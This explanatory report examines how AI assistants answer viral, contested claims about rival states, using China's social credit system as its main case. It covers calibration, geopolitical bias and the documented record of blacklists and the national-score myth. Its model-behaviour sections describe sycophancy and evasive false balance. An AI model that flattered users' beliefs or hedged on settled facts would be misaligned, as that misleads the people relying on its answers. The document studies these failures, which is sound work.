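# How language models should answer viral but contested claims about rival states

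## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about foreign governments, including stories that have spread widely on little evidence. These questions are harder to answer when the government in the story is an adversary of the user's own country. Many people already believe the story, hardly anyone has checked it, and the accused government denies it, as it would whether or not the story were true. A typical question is "What happens in China if your social credit score drops?"

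The question wrongly assumes that people in China have such a score. China's *social credit system* is a collection of blacklists, compliance records and local schemes meant to enforce laws and promote trustworthiness. Some cities have tried out points for residents, but there is no national score. Many people abroad know the idea from jokes. In memes described by Vice, a person gains 20 points for limiting video game play and loses 30,000,000 for calling Taiwan a country. Kendra Schaefer of the Beijing consultancy Trivium China, who tracks the real system, told Vice that this was "pretty funny" but "not very accurate".

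An assistant can fail the person who asks this question by repeating the myth and explaining what happens to people below a certain score. The user then comes away believing something false. There is plenty of material to support such an answer. As recently as September 2026, *Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки* (Nesterenko, 2026), a piece for the Ukrainian television channel 2+2, described a single database that combines street cameras, bank transactions and online behaviour, and a low rating that stops people buying tickets for flights and fast trains. Vincent Brussee, an analyst at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, argues in *China's social credit score* that the myth also harms people in China, because talk of a largely fictional score draws attention away from the surveillance they actually live under.

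The dismissive answer, by contrast, calls the whole thing a Western invention. This hides real cases and leaves users unable to make sense of them. *The Complicated Truth About China's Social Credit System* (2022) recounts how Chinese authorities arrested and fined the journalist Liu Hu, who wrote about censorship and corruption, and how he ended up on a blacklist. The dismissive answer also contradicts reports in China's own state media. *严重失信主体名单管理制度出台 金融信用监管闭环加快形成* (Ni, 2026), on the site of the state news agency Xinhua, describes new rules for a financial-sector blacklist, in force since 1 October 2026. The rules cover offences such as loan fraud. An economist Ni interviewed said their core was joint punishment by several agencies, so that a breach in one place brings restrictions everywhere.

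An evasive answer says that the subject is complex and that views differ, which may look like the safe choice to a developer. An early example appears in *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?* (2023), in which a GPT model moderated an online argument about social credit. The model acknowledged "different perspectives" on the system and asked for evidence, but then mentioned "the social credit score in China" as though such a score existed, leaving the myth uncorrected. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a similar fault, "false balance toward absent parties", in which a model hedges on something correct to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. A model is right to decline to give a verdict when the evidence is too thin, but it should then tell the user what evidence is missing and why.

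### What makes a claim viral and contested

A *contested claim* is a factual claim that informed sources disagree about or that the public evidence is too thin to settle. The viral claims about rival states that assistants find hard to handle also rest on few independent sources and accuse governments that limit outside checking.

US Vice President Mike Pence called China's social credit system "Orwellian" in a speech in October 2018, and Horsley answered him that year in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, a commentary carried by Brookings. Brussee quotes similar statements from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including one that a score of 950 leads to re-education. This repetition shows that people find the story worth passing on, but it isn't evidence that the story is true.

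Counting outlets does not help much either. On 1 November 2026, the Indian news agency IANS published *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns*, and Indus Age, a newspaper for Indians in Australia, ran a story under the same headline. A user who searches will see two publications on two continents. The IANS story rests on one study by one Chinese legal scholar, which IANS knew from someone else's report. The scholar may well be right, but the second headline is not additional evidence.

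Outsiders have difficulty checking claims about events in China. In the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China's *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026), 94% of surveyed correspondents said that reporting conditions there usually or almost always fall short of international standards, and 64% said that police or other officials had obstructed their work. Reporters Without Borders, which ranks 180 countries and territories by press freedom, put China 178th in 2026, between Iran and North Korea, and Russia 172nd, according to the text on ReliefWeb.

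Where reporters cannot work freely, a lack of confirmation counts less against a story than it would elsewhere, because confirmation would be hard to get even if the story were true. But secrecy is not evidence for any particular story, and it leads to false ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) includes a case from Hong Kong, where police used force inside a metro station on 31 August 2019. Rumours followed, and the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion. Such suspicion may be reasonable even when a specific rumour is wrong.

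### Whose rival?

A *rival state* is a government that the user's or the developer's own country treats as an adversary, so the list changes with the person asking. Public opinion is only a rough guide to how governments treat each other, but it shows how much the lists differ. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Consider the U.S. an Important Ally* reports which country people in 25 countries named in early 2025 as the greatest threat to their own. China was the most common answer among Americans (42%), the United States among Mexicans (68%), and Turkey among Greeks (74%).

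The lists also change over time. The share of Canadians who named the United States rose from 20% in 2019 to 59% in 2025. In a March 2026 Politico poll of six EU countries, 70% of people saw Russia as a threat to Europe, 36% saw the United States as one, and 29% saw China as one (bne IntelliNews, *Europeans fear Washington more than Beijing for the first time, Politico reports*, 2026). In a worldwide survey that year for the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, people named the United States as the greatest threat to the world more often than any country except Russia and Israel (Cyprus Mail, *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds*, 2026).

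The same assistant serves people in all these places. If its developer trained it to accept accusations against Beijing on thin evidence but demand proof of accusations against Washington, it would present American loyalties as facts to a user in Mexico City. American users would also be worse off, because claims about their own government are the ones they can act on as voters. The home country is not always open, either. The United States fell seven places to 64th in the same press freedom ranking, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

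The same standard will not always produce the same verdict. A country with public court records and a working press produces more evidence, so an assistant can often confirm or reject claims about it more firmly. The standard rules out any answer that would change if someone swapped the countries' names and left the evidence alone.

### Four kinds of claim

Viral claims about rival states turn out in different ways, and it helps to keep four kinds apart.

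- *False.* The 30,000,000 points for calling Taiwan a country are a joke that some people take literally.
- *Exaggerated from something real.* The national score belongs here. Blacklists exist, and so do local points schemes and private loyalty programmes, and Horsley thinks that people abroad ran them together.
- *True but officially denied.* In May 1960 the United States said that an aircraft missing near the Soviet border had been on a weather research flight. It was a U-2 spy plane, and the Soviet Union had the pilot.
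- *Unresolved.* Where the virus that causes Covid-19 came from is still an open question, partly because China has not shared early data that investigators asked for.

True, false and unresolved claims can look much the same on the day the user asks, with many posts, one or two original sources and a government denial. Each of the three bad answers also suits one kind of claim. Credulity would have worked in the U-2 case, dismissal works on the Taiwan joke, and evasion does the least harm when nobody knows the truth. An assistant that habitually gives one of these answers will therefore be right often enough for its developer to miss the problem.

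A single viral story usually contains more than one kind of claim. The question about the falling score combines several *component claims*, meaning parts that someone could check separately: that a score exists, that it covers everyone, that political speech lowers it, and that a low one brings penalties. Even the wilder parts may have a real case behind them. Nesterenko writes that good schools can turn away children from untrustworthy families, and Horsley mentions a case that involved a blacklist but no score: a university wrongly refused a student because his father had not repaid a bank loan.

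### How an assistant arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on the text before it. Its answer to the social credit question depends on two periods of training, anything it looks up, and how the user phrased the question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains the training plainly.

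In *pretraining*, developers train the model over weeks or months to predict an immense body of text, much of it from the internet. That text contains both the myth and the correction. In July 2019, *Global AI Ethics* (2019) stated that no unified national score existed, while *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) stated that China bans people from flights and hotels for poor scores. Both are academic papers written in similar prose, and prediction by itself doesn't label either one as right. A version that thousands of people have written down will also tend to influence the model more than one that only a few specialists have.

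*Post-training* turns the resulting base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have it produce its own answers and reward the ones that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model picks up much of its manner at this stage, including when to correct a user, hedge or refuse. The raters' tastes and the company's policy also influence this behaviour. A company that penalises anything resembling a political opinion may get an assistant that says "views differ" about matters of fact.

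Most assistants can also use *retrieval*, which means searching the web or a database while answering and adding the results to the model's input. A model that finished training in early 2026 can get information about the October blacklist rules only through retrieval. But the same search can also return Nesterenko's piece or two copies of one agency story.

Finally, the wording of a question can affect the model's answer. "What happens if your score drops?" contains a *false presupposition*, an untrue assumption built into the question, whereas "Does China give its citizens a social credit score?" can be answered with a no. The user may want the same information in both cases, but the first version pushes the model towards describing a consequence. A *leading prompt* is a question worded as if the claim were already known to be true or false.

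How to fix an error depends on where it came from. A good search can correct an outdated fact from pretraining, but it will do little for a model that learned in post-training to avoid the subject.

### Calibration, sycophancy and geopolitical bias

*Calibration* is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant gives each of many claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them should prove true.

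Suppose four assistants each state how probable it is that each of ten viral claims about various governments is true, and that five of the claims are true and five false. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, averaged here over the ten claims. A lower score is better.

| The assistant's habit | Probabilities | Calibration | Brier score |
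|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every accusation | 95% for all ten | 45 points too high | 0.45 |
| Dismisses every accusation | 5% for all ten | 45 points too low | 0.45 |
| Never takes a position | 50% for all ten | exact | 0.25 |
| Weighs each claim | 80% for five, of which four are true; 20% for five, of which one is true | exact | 0.16 |

The believer and the dismisser do equally badly. The more surprising row is the one for the assistant that never takes a position, because its calibration is perfect and its answers are useless: it has told the user nothing about which claims to believe. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to the overall success rate shows no calibration error at all, while right and wrong answers get identical scores. A useful assistant has to be calibrated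 and also has to tell claims apart, and the Brier score rewards both. (Ten claims are far too few for a real test. Even an assistant with perfect calibration would see exactly seven out of ten of its 70% claims come true only about 27% of the time.)

Language models do not naturally match their confidence to the evidence. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model learns from text how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. It can write "experts agree" or "reportedly" whether or not the evidence justifies the phrase.

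*Sycophancy* means giving a user's view more weight than the evidence warrants. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) define it similarly for factual questions. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) extends the word to affirming a user at the expense of independent judgement, even when no factual error results. *SWAY* (2026) reports earlier research finding that sycophancy can harm users by making them more certain of what they already thought without bringing them closer to the truth.

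*Geopolitical bias* is a difference in a model's judgements that depends on which country is named and not on the evidence. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) measured it by writing short accounts of international incidents with blanks for two countries, filling in different names, and having models choose which side had acted more justifiably. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) used historical events on which national accounts conflict, and found that models favoured some countries' versions. The nationality of a model's maker does not reliably predict which way the model will err. Bladon and Bent found that post-training pushed models towards their maker's country at six of seven laboratories, but *PowerBench* (2026), which tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries, found that both American and Chinese models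 leaned against the United States.

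## What scholarship establishes about China's social credit system

Judging whether a model's answer about social credit is biased requires knowing what the evidence supports. Much of that evidence is public. Chinese ministries, courts and cities have put thousands of rules and lists online, and a small group of researchers abroad has read them closely. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2022), one of the broadest surveys, draws on 1,456 national and provincial documents from 2003 to 2020 and about a thousand more from cities. Brussee wrote it with Katja Drinhausen, so it is not independent of his article on the myth.

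The popular story contains at least six component claims, which differ a good deal in how well they hold up.

| Component claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Every citizen has a national score | Neither the founding plan nor the system as built includes one. Agencies keep records on people and put some on lists. | False |
| Courts and agencies run blacklists that restrict travel and spending | Published court rules, official counts, named people | True |
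| Some cities ran point systems | Local rules and participation figures. By 2021 the surviving schemes were voluntary and mostly small. | True, often exaggerated |
| The private Sesame Credit score is the state's score | A company runs it for its own customers, though it has used court blacklist data. | False, with a real link behind it |
| Officials use the system to punish political dissent | Several documented cases. This is not the system's main use, and nobody has published a count. | Partly true, scale unknown |
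| A national score is planned | The government's 2026 evaluation plan covers companies. No known plan covers citizens. | False on present evidence |

### Why there is no national score

In June 2014, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the system's founding plan, the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014–2020)*. It covered honesty in government, business, society and the courts. The planners wanted agencies to record who broke the rules, share those records, and reward or punish people and firms accordingly. The plan did not include a score for each citizen. Many people abroad mistook the end date in the title for the launch date of a single system. By 2020, according to MERICS, China had a "system of systems" involving 47 institutions, some of them pursuing conflicting aims.

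Every citizen has an identity number, which agencies use to attach records to the right person. This is about as close as the real system comes to the myth, since nobody adds the records up into a total.

The state would also have had trouble calculating a score for each citizen. MERICS reports that only 10% to 25% of the records on various sectoral blacklists reached the central social credit databases. Many of the cities Beijing picked as models boasted of collecting over a billion pieces of information, but the researchers found at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. Some kept their records in Excel and posted them online as news items or even images.

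Public documents can't completely rule out a secret social credit score, but it would be a strange thing to build. Blacklists deter people because everyone can see them, and a score that decided who got a train ticket or a school place would require instructions to a very large number of clerks and head teachers, some of whom would reveal it. China does keep covert databases on people, but outsiders found out about the best-known one, a police system in Xinjiang called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform.

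### How someone gets onto the judgment defaulter list

The *judgment defaulter list*, the courts' blacklist of people and firms found to have evaded a judgment, is the part of the system most likely to affect an ordinary person. It accounted for 70% to 90% of blacklistings in the 28 model cities. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, created the list in 2013 and revised its rules in 2017.

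Suppose a builder loses a lawsuit over a debt of 80,000 yuan and misses the payment deadline. His creditor asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court sends the builder a notice that tells him to pay and declare his assets, and warns him about the list. It then searches for his assets itself. More than ten agencies help with the search, including the police ministry, the central bank and the civil aviation regulator, according to Cao (2026) in *China courts step up enforcement, punish thousands for defying rulings*.

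If the builder still doesn't pay, the court can restrict his spending. Under rules the Supreme People's Court revised in 2015, he may not fly, take any seat on the fastest class of train, stay in starred hotels, buy property or send his children to expensive private schools. A court can impose these restrictions even on a debtor who has no money.

A debtor doesn't go on the court's blacklist just for running out of money. GMT8 Press' *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement* reports that the court considers debtors "untrustworthy" if they can pay and don't, or if they resist enforcement, and "incapable" if they have nothing left to seize. The 2017 rules also cover people who hide assets, stage sham lawsuits, lie about what they own or break the spending restrictions. Those restrictions can stop a person from flying even if they aren't on the list,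 so a news report that someone "was blacklisted" may refer to either measure.

Once the builder is on the list, the court publishes his name and identification details online. The spending restrictions apply to him automatically, and other agencies add their own, such as a ban on government contracts. Evading these measures can be a crime. Courts convicted 4,461 people in 2025 of refusing to comply with judgments, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026. The court also described a case in which prosecutors charged a debtor who obtained a temporary exemption from the restrictions by claiming to need medical treatment, then went abroad to gamble.

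Debtors usually get off the list by paying, and the court then has three working days to delete the name. The court must also delete it if the two sides settle and the debtor keeps to the settlement, or if the creditor asks and the court agrees. Entries for obstruction or evasion normally last two years, and the court can add up to three more in serious cases. An entry for simply refusing to pay has no fixed end. A debtor who thinks the court made a mistake can ask for a correction, and the court has 15 days to decide. The debtor can then appeal to the next court up, but stays on the list during the appeal.

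### The latest counts

The list is shrinking. In 2024 the courts added 2.457 million entries, 23.4% fewer than the year before, and removed 2.821 million through *credit repair*, the official term for putting a breach right and getting the penalty lifted. Zhitong Finance (2025), a Chinese financial news service, relayed these figures from the courts. The list had never shrunk in a previous year, as China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) also reported. In the first half of 2025 the courts added 1.033 million entries and removed about 1.116 million. In March 2026 the Supreme People's Court told the national legislature that the number of people on the list had fallen by a further 5.2% in 2025.

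(English summaries of these figures need care. The headline of GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025) has new entries falling by 1.1158 million compared with a year earlier. That is the number cleared. New entries fell by 2.46%, or roughly 26,000.)

The court did not say how many names remain. The Financial Times reported a total of 8.54 million in December 2023, about 0.6% of the population. A few years earlier, MERICS had found just over 700,000 people and companies across all blacklists in the 28 cities it studied, equal to 0.5% of the residents.

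The list of debtors is shorter partly because the policy changed, so it does not necessarily show that more people are paying their debts. Judges now keep debtors with no assets off the list, and give some who seem willing and able to pay a grace period before listing them. In one case, a court in Anhui province brokered a settlement that let a food supplier keep trading, and the firm later repaid 9 million yuan on time. The list did not shrink for lack of debtors, since Chinese courts closed 15.6% more enforcement cases in 2025 than in 2024. The changes are sensible, but they make the yearly totals a poor measure of how honest debtors are or how hard the courts pursue them.

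### City points and Sesame Credit

The story of a score for good behaviour has a basis in real local schemes. In 2010 Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, gave residents points and sorted them into grades from A to D. People could lose points for unpaid loans, traffic offences, and petitioning the authorities in ways officials disapproved of. Chinese state media attacked the scheme, and some commentators compared it to the "good citizen" certificates issued under Japanese occupation. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, later started residents on 1,000 points and deducted five for a traffic ticket.

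Most city schemes were much milder. MERICS found that by 2021 they resembled airline loyalty programmes. Joining was voluntary, and the worst that could happen was losing access to minor rewards. The central government had banned punishments for low scores, fearing overreach and a public backlash. Only about 15% of people in Hangzhou had joined, 5% in Xiamen and 1.5% in Wuhu, and fewer still used their accounts regularly. Weihai decided to leave jaywalking and running red lights out of its scheme. Suzhou planned to work with gaming platforms to deduct points from video gamers, but never carried out the plan. Someone who read only about the plan could reasonably believe that China penalises people for playing video games.

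Sesame Credit, by contrast, gives individuals a three-digit score, from 350 to 950. Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, launched it in 2015 for users of its payment app. This scale may be the source of the 950 score that leads to re-education in the story quoted earlier. Customers with high scores could, for example, rent things without a deposit. Early plans for the government system included the technology companies, but officials dropped the companies because they feared side effects and a backlash.

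The companies that run private scores also exchange data with the state, as Shazeda Ahmed pointed out in *The Messy Truth About Social Credit* (2019). Sesame Credit used the courts' list of defaulters, so a court decision could lower someone's private score. An assistant should therefore say both that Sesame Credit is a private score and that the company has used government blacklists. Leaving out the blacklists would make the score seem more separate from the state than it is.

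China's central bank also keeps ordinary loan records in a separate database. Under a one-off policy, the bank stops displaying payments of up to 10,000 yuan missed from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid in full by 31 March 2026. A headline about China "wiping bad credit" may well refer to these records, which have nothing to do with good citizenship.

### Companies, and the rules of 2025 and 2026

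The system deals mainly with companies. Its architects worried about unsafe food, and about polluters and fraudsters who could break the law in one province and start again in another. Each company now has a single identification number, under which agencies record its permits, penalties and blacklistings. When an agency blacklists a company for a serious breach, the penalties can also fall on its legal representative and whoever was directly responsible, so a person can face restrictions over a factory's emissions. Companies were also more likely than people to be on a blacklist in 2019. According to MERICS, 1.1% of companies nationwide were on one that year.

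Since about 2020 the central government has spent much of its effort tidying up the system's rules. Guidance issued that year reserved the label of severe untrustworthiness for serious violations of the law that also threaten health and safety, disrupt the market or breach defence obligations. In March 2025, when much of the foreign attention had gone, the Communist Party's central office and the State Council's office jointly issued guidelines on improving the whole system. Larry Catá Backer, an American law professor who posted the guidelines on his blog, remarked that social credit "was once a 'thing' both in China and in the West".

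The most practical changes concern credit repair. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued new measures in November 2025 that took effect on 1 April 2026, as the law firm CMS explains in *Regulatory Update of the Credit Repair Mechanism* (2025). Repair leaves the record in place and changes its status from unrepaired to repaired, according to an October 2026 article in the state newspaper Economic Daily.

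*今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用* (Liu, 2026) reports that the tax authorities removed 12,028 names from their public list of serious offenders in the first nine months of 2026. Only 1,219 of these came off early by paying what they owed, which totalled 1.355 billion yuan. The average was about 1.1 million yuan each, so these were far more serious cases than the jaywalking in the popular story.

In spring 2026, the State Council's office published a plan that sounds a little like the myth of a national score. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes unified national rules for evaluating credit status. The rules cover companies, and one stated purpose is to help small firms borrow. Someone who sees only "China", "unified" and "credit evaluation" in a search result could easily report that the national score has arrived. Individual regulators have meanwhile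 kept revising their own blacklists. The market regulator's new rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Lexis China's *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026), and the financial regulator's took effect in October.

China still seems to have no national law unifying the social credit system. Officials had a first draft for internal review in December 2020, and the planning commission published a version for comment in November 2022. The legislature had not enacted it when NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* (2026) was last updated, on 17 January. Changhao's *2025 Recording & Review Report* lists the bills that a spokesman named in April when he previewed the year's programme. The law is not among them, though it may be one of the backup projects, which he did not name. It was also missing from the bills announced for the August session.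 Without a national law, "credit" has no single legal definition, and local officials remain largely free to decide what counts as a breach of it.

### Coercion

The system can still do harm. The lists enforce Chinese law, which includes censorship rules. MERICS describes two further dangers: officials can use a blacklist to punish unrelated conduct, and institutions can apply it to people it was never meant to cover. There are documented cases of both.

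The journalist Liu Hu, whose blacklisting came up earlier, lost a defamation case over something he had written and later couldn't buy a plane ticket. The lawyer Li Xiaolin learned in 2016 that he too was on the list, when he tried to fly home from a work trip. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch recounts in *China's Chilling 'Social Credit' Blacklist* (2017) that a court had ordered him to apologise in a defamation case and then judged his apology insincere.

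Both men were formally on the list for failing to carry out a court order. Chinese officials can truthfully say that no rule provides for blacklisting critics, even though criticism led to the blacklisting in both cases. The decisive step came earlier, when a court that answers to the Communist Party ruled that a piece of criticism was defamatory, and an assistant that checks only the list's rules will miss that ruling.

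Other cases didn't need a lawsuit. In 2020, parents in Inner Mongolia took their children out of school in protest against a curriculum that required more teaching in Mandarin, and officials threatened them with blacklisting. In Anqing, one of the model cities, officials blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance taking away someone with suspected Covid-19. Some cities listed people just for not wearing a mask. (The Inner Mongolian case is evidence of a threat. It doesn't show that officials carried it out.)

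The penalties also affect defaulters' relatives. The rules bar defaulters from paying for expensive private schools, but some public schools went beyond the rules by refusing places to children whose parents were on the list.

Small debts can also lead to exit bans. MERICS cites a Wuhan court announcement that barred people from leaving China because they owed 593.55 yuan, then less than 90 US dollars.

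The Chinese state has much harsher tools than social credit for serious political cases. In the same report that gave the figures for the defaulter list, the Supreme People's Court mentioned the conviction of Li Yanhe, a publisher based in Taiwan, for inciting secession. He went to prison under ordinary criminal law. Political surveillance runs mostly through police programmes that MERICS considers far more invasive than social credit. A user who asks how China punishes dissent needs to hear about criminal prosecution and police surveillance first.

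### What people in China think of it

Surveys have found strong support. Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed 2,209 internet users for *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019). About 80% approved of social credit systems and only 1% disapproved. But most respondents used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, and only 7% knew they were in one run by a local government, so many were probably approving of something similar to a customer rewards program.

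Support for the system also depends on what people have heard about it. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao ran a survey experiment on 750 university students in three regions. Support fell significantly among students who read about the system's potential for repression, but it did not rise among those who read about its role in keeping social order. The most likely explanation is that the students had often heard about the system's role in keeping order but rarely about its potential for repression. Xu, Kostka and Cao also examined 650 reports in state media and found that about 18 of them (2.8%) were negative.

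Students are not typical of China's population, and a drop in support on a questionnaire may not last. But the researchers assigned the information at random, so the experiment is good evidence that some of the approval depends on ignorance. It counts against the common readings of the surveys that Chinese people have looked at the system and endorsed it, or that they secretly hate it and are afraid to say so. Fear of speaking openly could explain some of the 80% approval, but it would not by itself explain why new information changed the students' answers.

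People can approve of the idea and still worry about the practice. MERICS cites a poll by the state newspaper China Youth Daily in which 83.9% of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it.

### Where the scholars differ

None of the main scholars believes the national score exists. They disagree about how worrying the real system is, largely because they compare it with different things.

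In *China through a glass, darkly* (2017), Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who runs a site that translates Chinese laws, compared the original documents with the foreign reporting. He found mostly blacklists and regulatory records where journalists had described an all-seeing algorithm. Daum and Horsley, also a lawyer, both see the system largely as a way to get people to obey laws and judgments they had been ignoring. This is the best-supported description of what most of the lists do, but "enforcing the law" sounds more reassuring than it should when the law restricts speech and the courts are not independent.

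In *China's Social Credit System* (2018), Rogier Creemers of Leiden University examines the system's origins and its designers' aims. He agrees that it is a loose collection of initiatives, but he places it in a long tradition in which the Chinese state takes charge of citizens' morals. On his reading, it is a means of social control that was still developing, which makes its clumsy spreadsheets less reassuring because the software can improve. Since 2018, Beijing has reined in the city scores and narrowed the definition of serious offences, which partly contradicts the more alarming version of this forecast. However, these were policy changes that Beijing could reverse.

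For *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards*, Engelmann, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) collected 194,829 records from Beijing's social credit website and 942 reports from the national one. The blacklist entries mostly explained which act had led to which penalty. Entries on the "red lists" of praiseworthy people and firms were much vaguer about what they had done to deserve praise. The penalties therefore looked fairly legalistic, at least on paper, and the moral teaching was mostly in the praise. These findings support Daum's account of the penalties and Creemers's account of the system's ambitions.

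Brussee stands somewhere between them. He thinks the system is too fragmented to work as the myth describes, but he sees the fragmentation itself as a danger because it leaves room for arbitrary local decisions. Ahmed and Kostka add the role of private companies and what the public knows, which a reading of government documents would miss. An assistant can report the agreement about the score with high confidence. It should present the question of how dangerous the system is as a real disagreement and explain what the answer depends on.

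### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people are on a list because of something they said. The official counts do not distinguish a builder who hid his savings from a journalist who refused to apologise. The known political cases became public because the people affected talked to reporters or human rights groups. Others may have kept quiet, so the handful of known cases is a minimum and a poor guide to the total.

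Researchers can't take a random sample of the defaulter list, trace each entry back to its judgment, and count how many began with criticism of an official, because many court records aren't public. In 2025, Chinese courts closed 36.2 million cases and put 10.98 million judgments and other rulings online. The gap between those figures overstates the secrecy, since some cases would never have produced a document to publish.

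The system is also hard to study because local rules are scattered across the websites of ministries, provinces and cities, and one city may list people for things that a neighbouring city does not. Most of MERICS's detailed figures date from 2021 or earlier, before the recent reforms, and newer figures come largely from the authorities who run the lists. Official statistics are good evidence that the lists exist and affect millions of people, since a government has little reason to invent that. They are weaker evidence that officials now use the lists fairly, because no independent body inside China is free to investigate this and publish its findings.

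## How such claims form and how they have turned out

The story of China's national score started from a real plan, and people added details from a company's product and a few city experiments. No single person invented it, and most of the people who passed it on seem to have believed it.

### A vague plan and an awkward translation

The State Council's 2014 planning outline set sweeping goals and left most of the details open. China's English-language media then described it in ways that were easy to misread. China Daily (2014) reported on the day the outline was released that the system would "assess individuals and government agencies", with records tied to identity card numbers. A month later, Yin (2014) wrote about a "national social assessment system" in *Credit Will Speak*, an article for the state magazine Beijing Review. Neither phrase mentions a score, but people who hear that a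 government will assess everyone by 2020 are likely to expect one.

Even critics who noticed the gaps tended to fill them with assumptions. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2017), a press freedom group, pointed out that the outline did not specify the grounds for blacklisting, how the government would collect its data, or how "the scores" would be used. The last point assumed that there would be scores. The vagueness may have suited Chinese officials. In Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!*, Daum and Schaefer discuss the part of the system meant to measure honesty, which Daum concedes is the loosest. The article suggests that the uncertainty about the system's reach could be intentional.

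Some of the early alarm came from people who knew China well. *Wrong values?* (Lagerkvist, 2015) described the plan as a "digital panopticon" that would register opinions and try to grade people's characters. Lagerkvist is a professor of Chinese, so a language barrier doesn't explain his reading. But he relied on reports by Chinese university researchers as well as government documents, and researchers often propose things that no government builds.

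Translation made matters worse for everyone else. The Chinese word *xinyong* can mean either credit or trust, and an American who reads "credit" will think of the three-digit score that lenders use. Another term, *zhengxin*, refers to the records that banks consult. In China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018), Daum says he translates it as "credit reporting" because it need not involve a score. The central bank's standard report on a borrower lists debts and obligations without adding them up. Horsley says translators often write "credit scoring" anyway.

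The state plan had no numerical score, but Sesame Credit, a private programme, did. *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* (Creemers, 2018) names the attention to this programme as one reason journalists thought the state system was about scoring. The detail about video games also came from Sesame Credit. One of its executives said that a person who buys diapers would seem more trustworthy than one who plays computer games all day. The company later denied that purchases affected scores. Shazeda Ahmed told China Digital Times that she had found many such oddly specific statements by company representatives, so foreign reporters had attributed a company's loose talk to the Chinese government rather than invented the detail.

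### One week in October 2015

The best-known version took shape within days. *In China, Your Credit Score Is Now Affected By Your Political Opinions* (2015), by the Swedish privacy activist Rick Falkvinge, claimed that China had a universal score from 350 to 950 that fell if a person or their friends posted the wrong opinions. The article appeared on the blog of Private Internet Access, which sells private browsing tools, as the link in Privacy Research Group's *PRG News Roundup* (2015) shows.

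The political part of the claim seems to have been a guess. BIIA, a credit-industry association, traced that autumn's articles to a press release from Alibaba's travel business, which offered customers with high scores easier visa applications. The release said scores depended on five factors, including "personal attributes" and "social network", and writers took these to cover political views and the views of friends. BIIA has an interest in defending credit scoring, but its account fits the articles. O'Neill, in *China's new credit reports are the government's latest censorship tool*, quotes the same five factors from an Alibaba press release and cites Falkvinge and a Swedish news site for the rest. O'Neill also found a real line in the 2014 outline about blacklisting people who spread rumours.

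On 5 October, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published *China's Nightmarish Citizen Scores Are a Warning For Americans* (Stanley, 2015), which listed the claims after the words "If that and the little other reporting I've seen is accurate". Two days later, the trade magazine Computerworld cited the ACLU in an article that opened with "In China, every citizen is being assigned a credit score". On 8 October, Stanley added a note to his post saying that he had begun to hear doubts about his source and wished he had been more explicit about the uncertainty. The next day, Forno (2015) sent the Computerworld opening to his mailing list in *Orwellian Citizen Score, China's credit score system, is a warning for Americans*, without mentioning the doubts.

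Other outlets copied the list too. Washington Examiner's *China's Terrifying New Technology for Controlling Citizens and How Yahoo Enabled It* introduced it as something the ACLU "reports", and Reason reproduced several of its points. Techdirt's *China Looks To Quell Dissent With 'Citizen Scores'* went further, saying the Chinese government had "mandated" the rating. Inverse's *The Chinese Government Is Suppressing Dissent Through Crappy Credit Scores* named Falkvinge as its source, but in 2018 the Atlantic's *China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone* credited a sentence of his only to "one internet privacy expert". The Independent's *China has made obedience to the State a game* relied on Extra Credits, a YouTube channel about video games. A reader could find the story in half a dozen respectable places without learning that much of it came from one blog post.

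City experiments made it look as though the plan was already under way. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) describes a national database that lists every citizen, but its examples of grades and scores, Suining's A-to-D grades and Rongcheng's points, are local. Daum said in the China Law & Policy interview that he had found no penalties for a bad score in any of the local schemes. That is slightly too strong, since Creemers mentions that a poor status in Rongcheng could deprive people of government jobs and contracts, though these were one city's rules.

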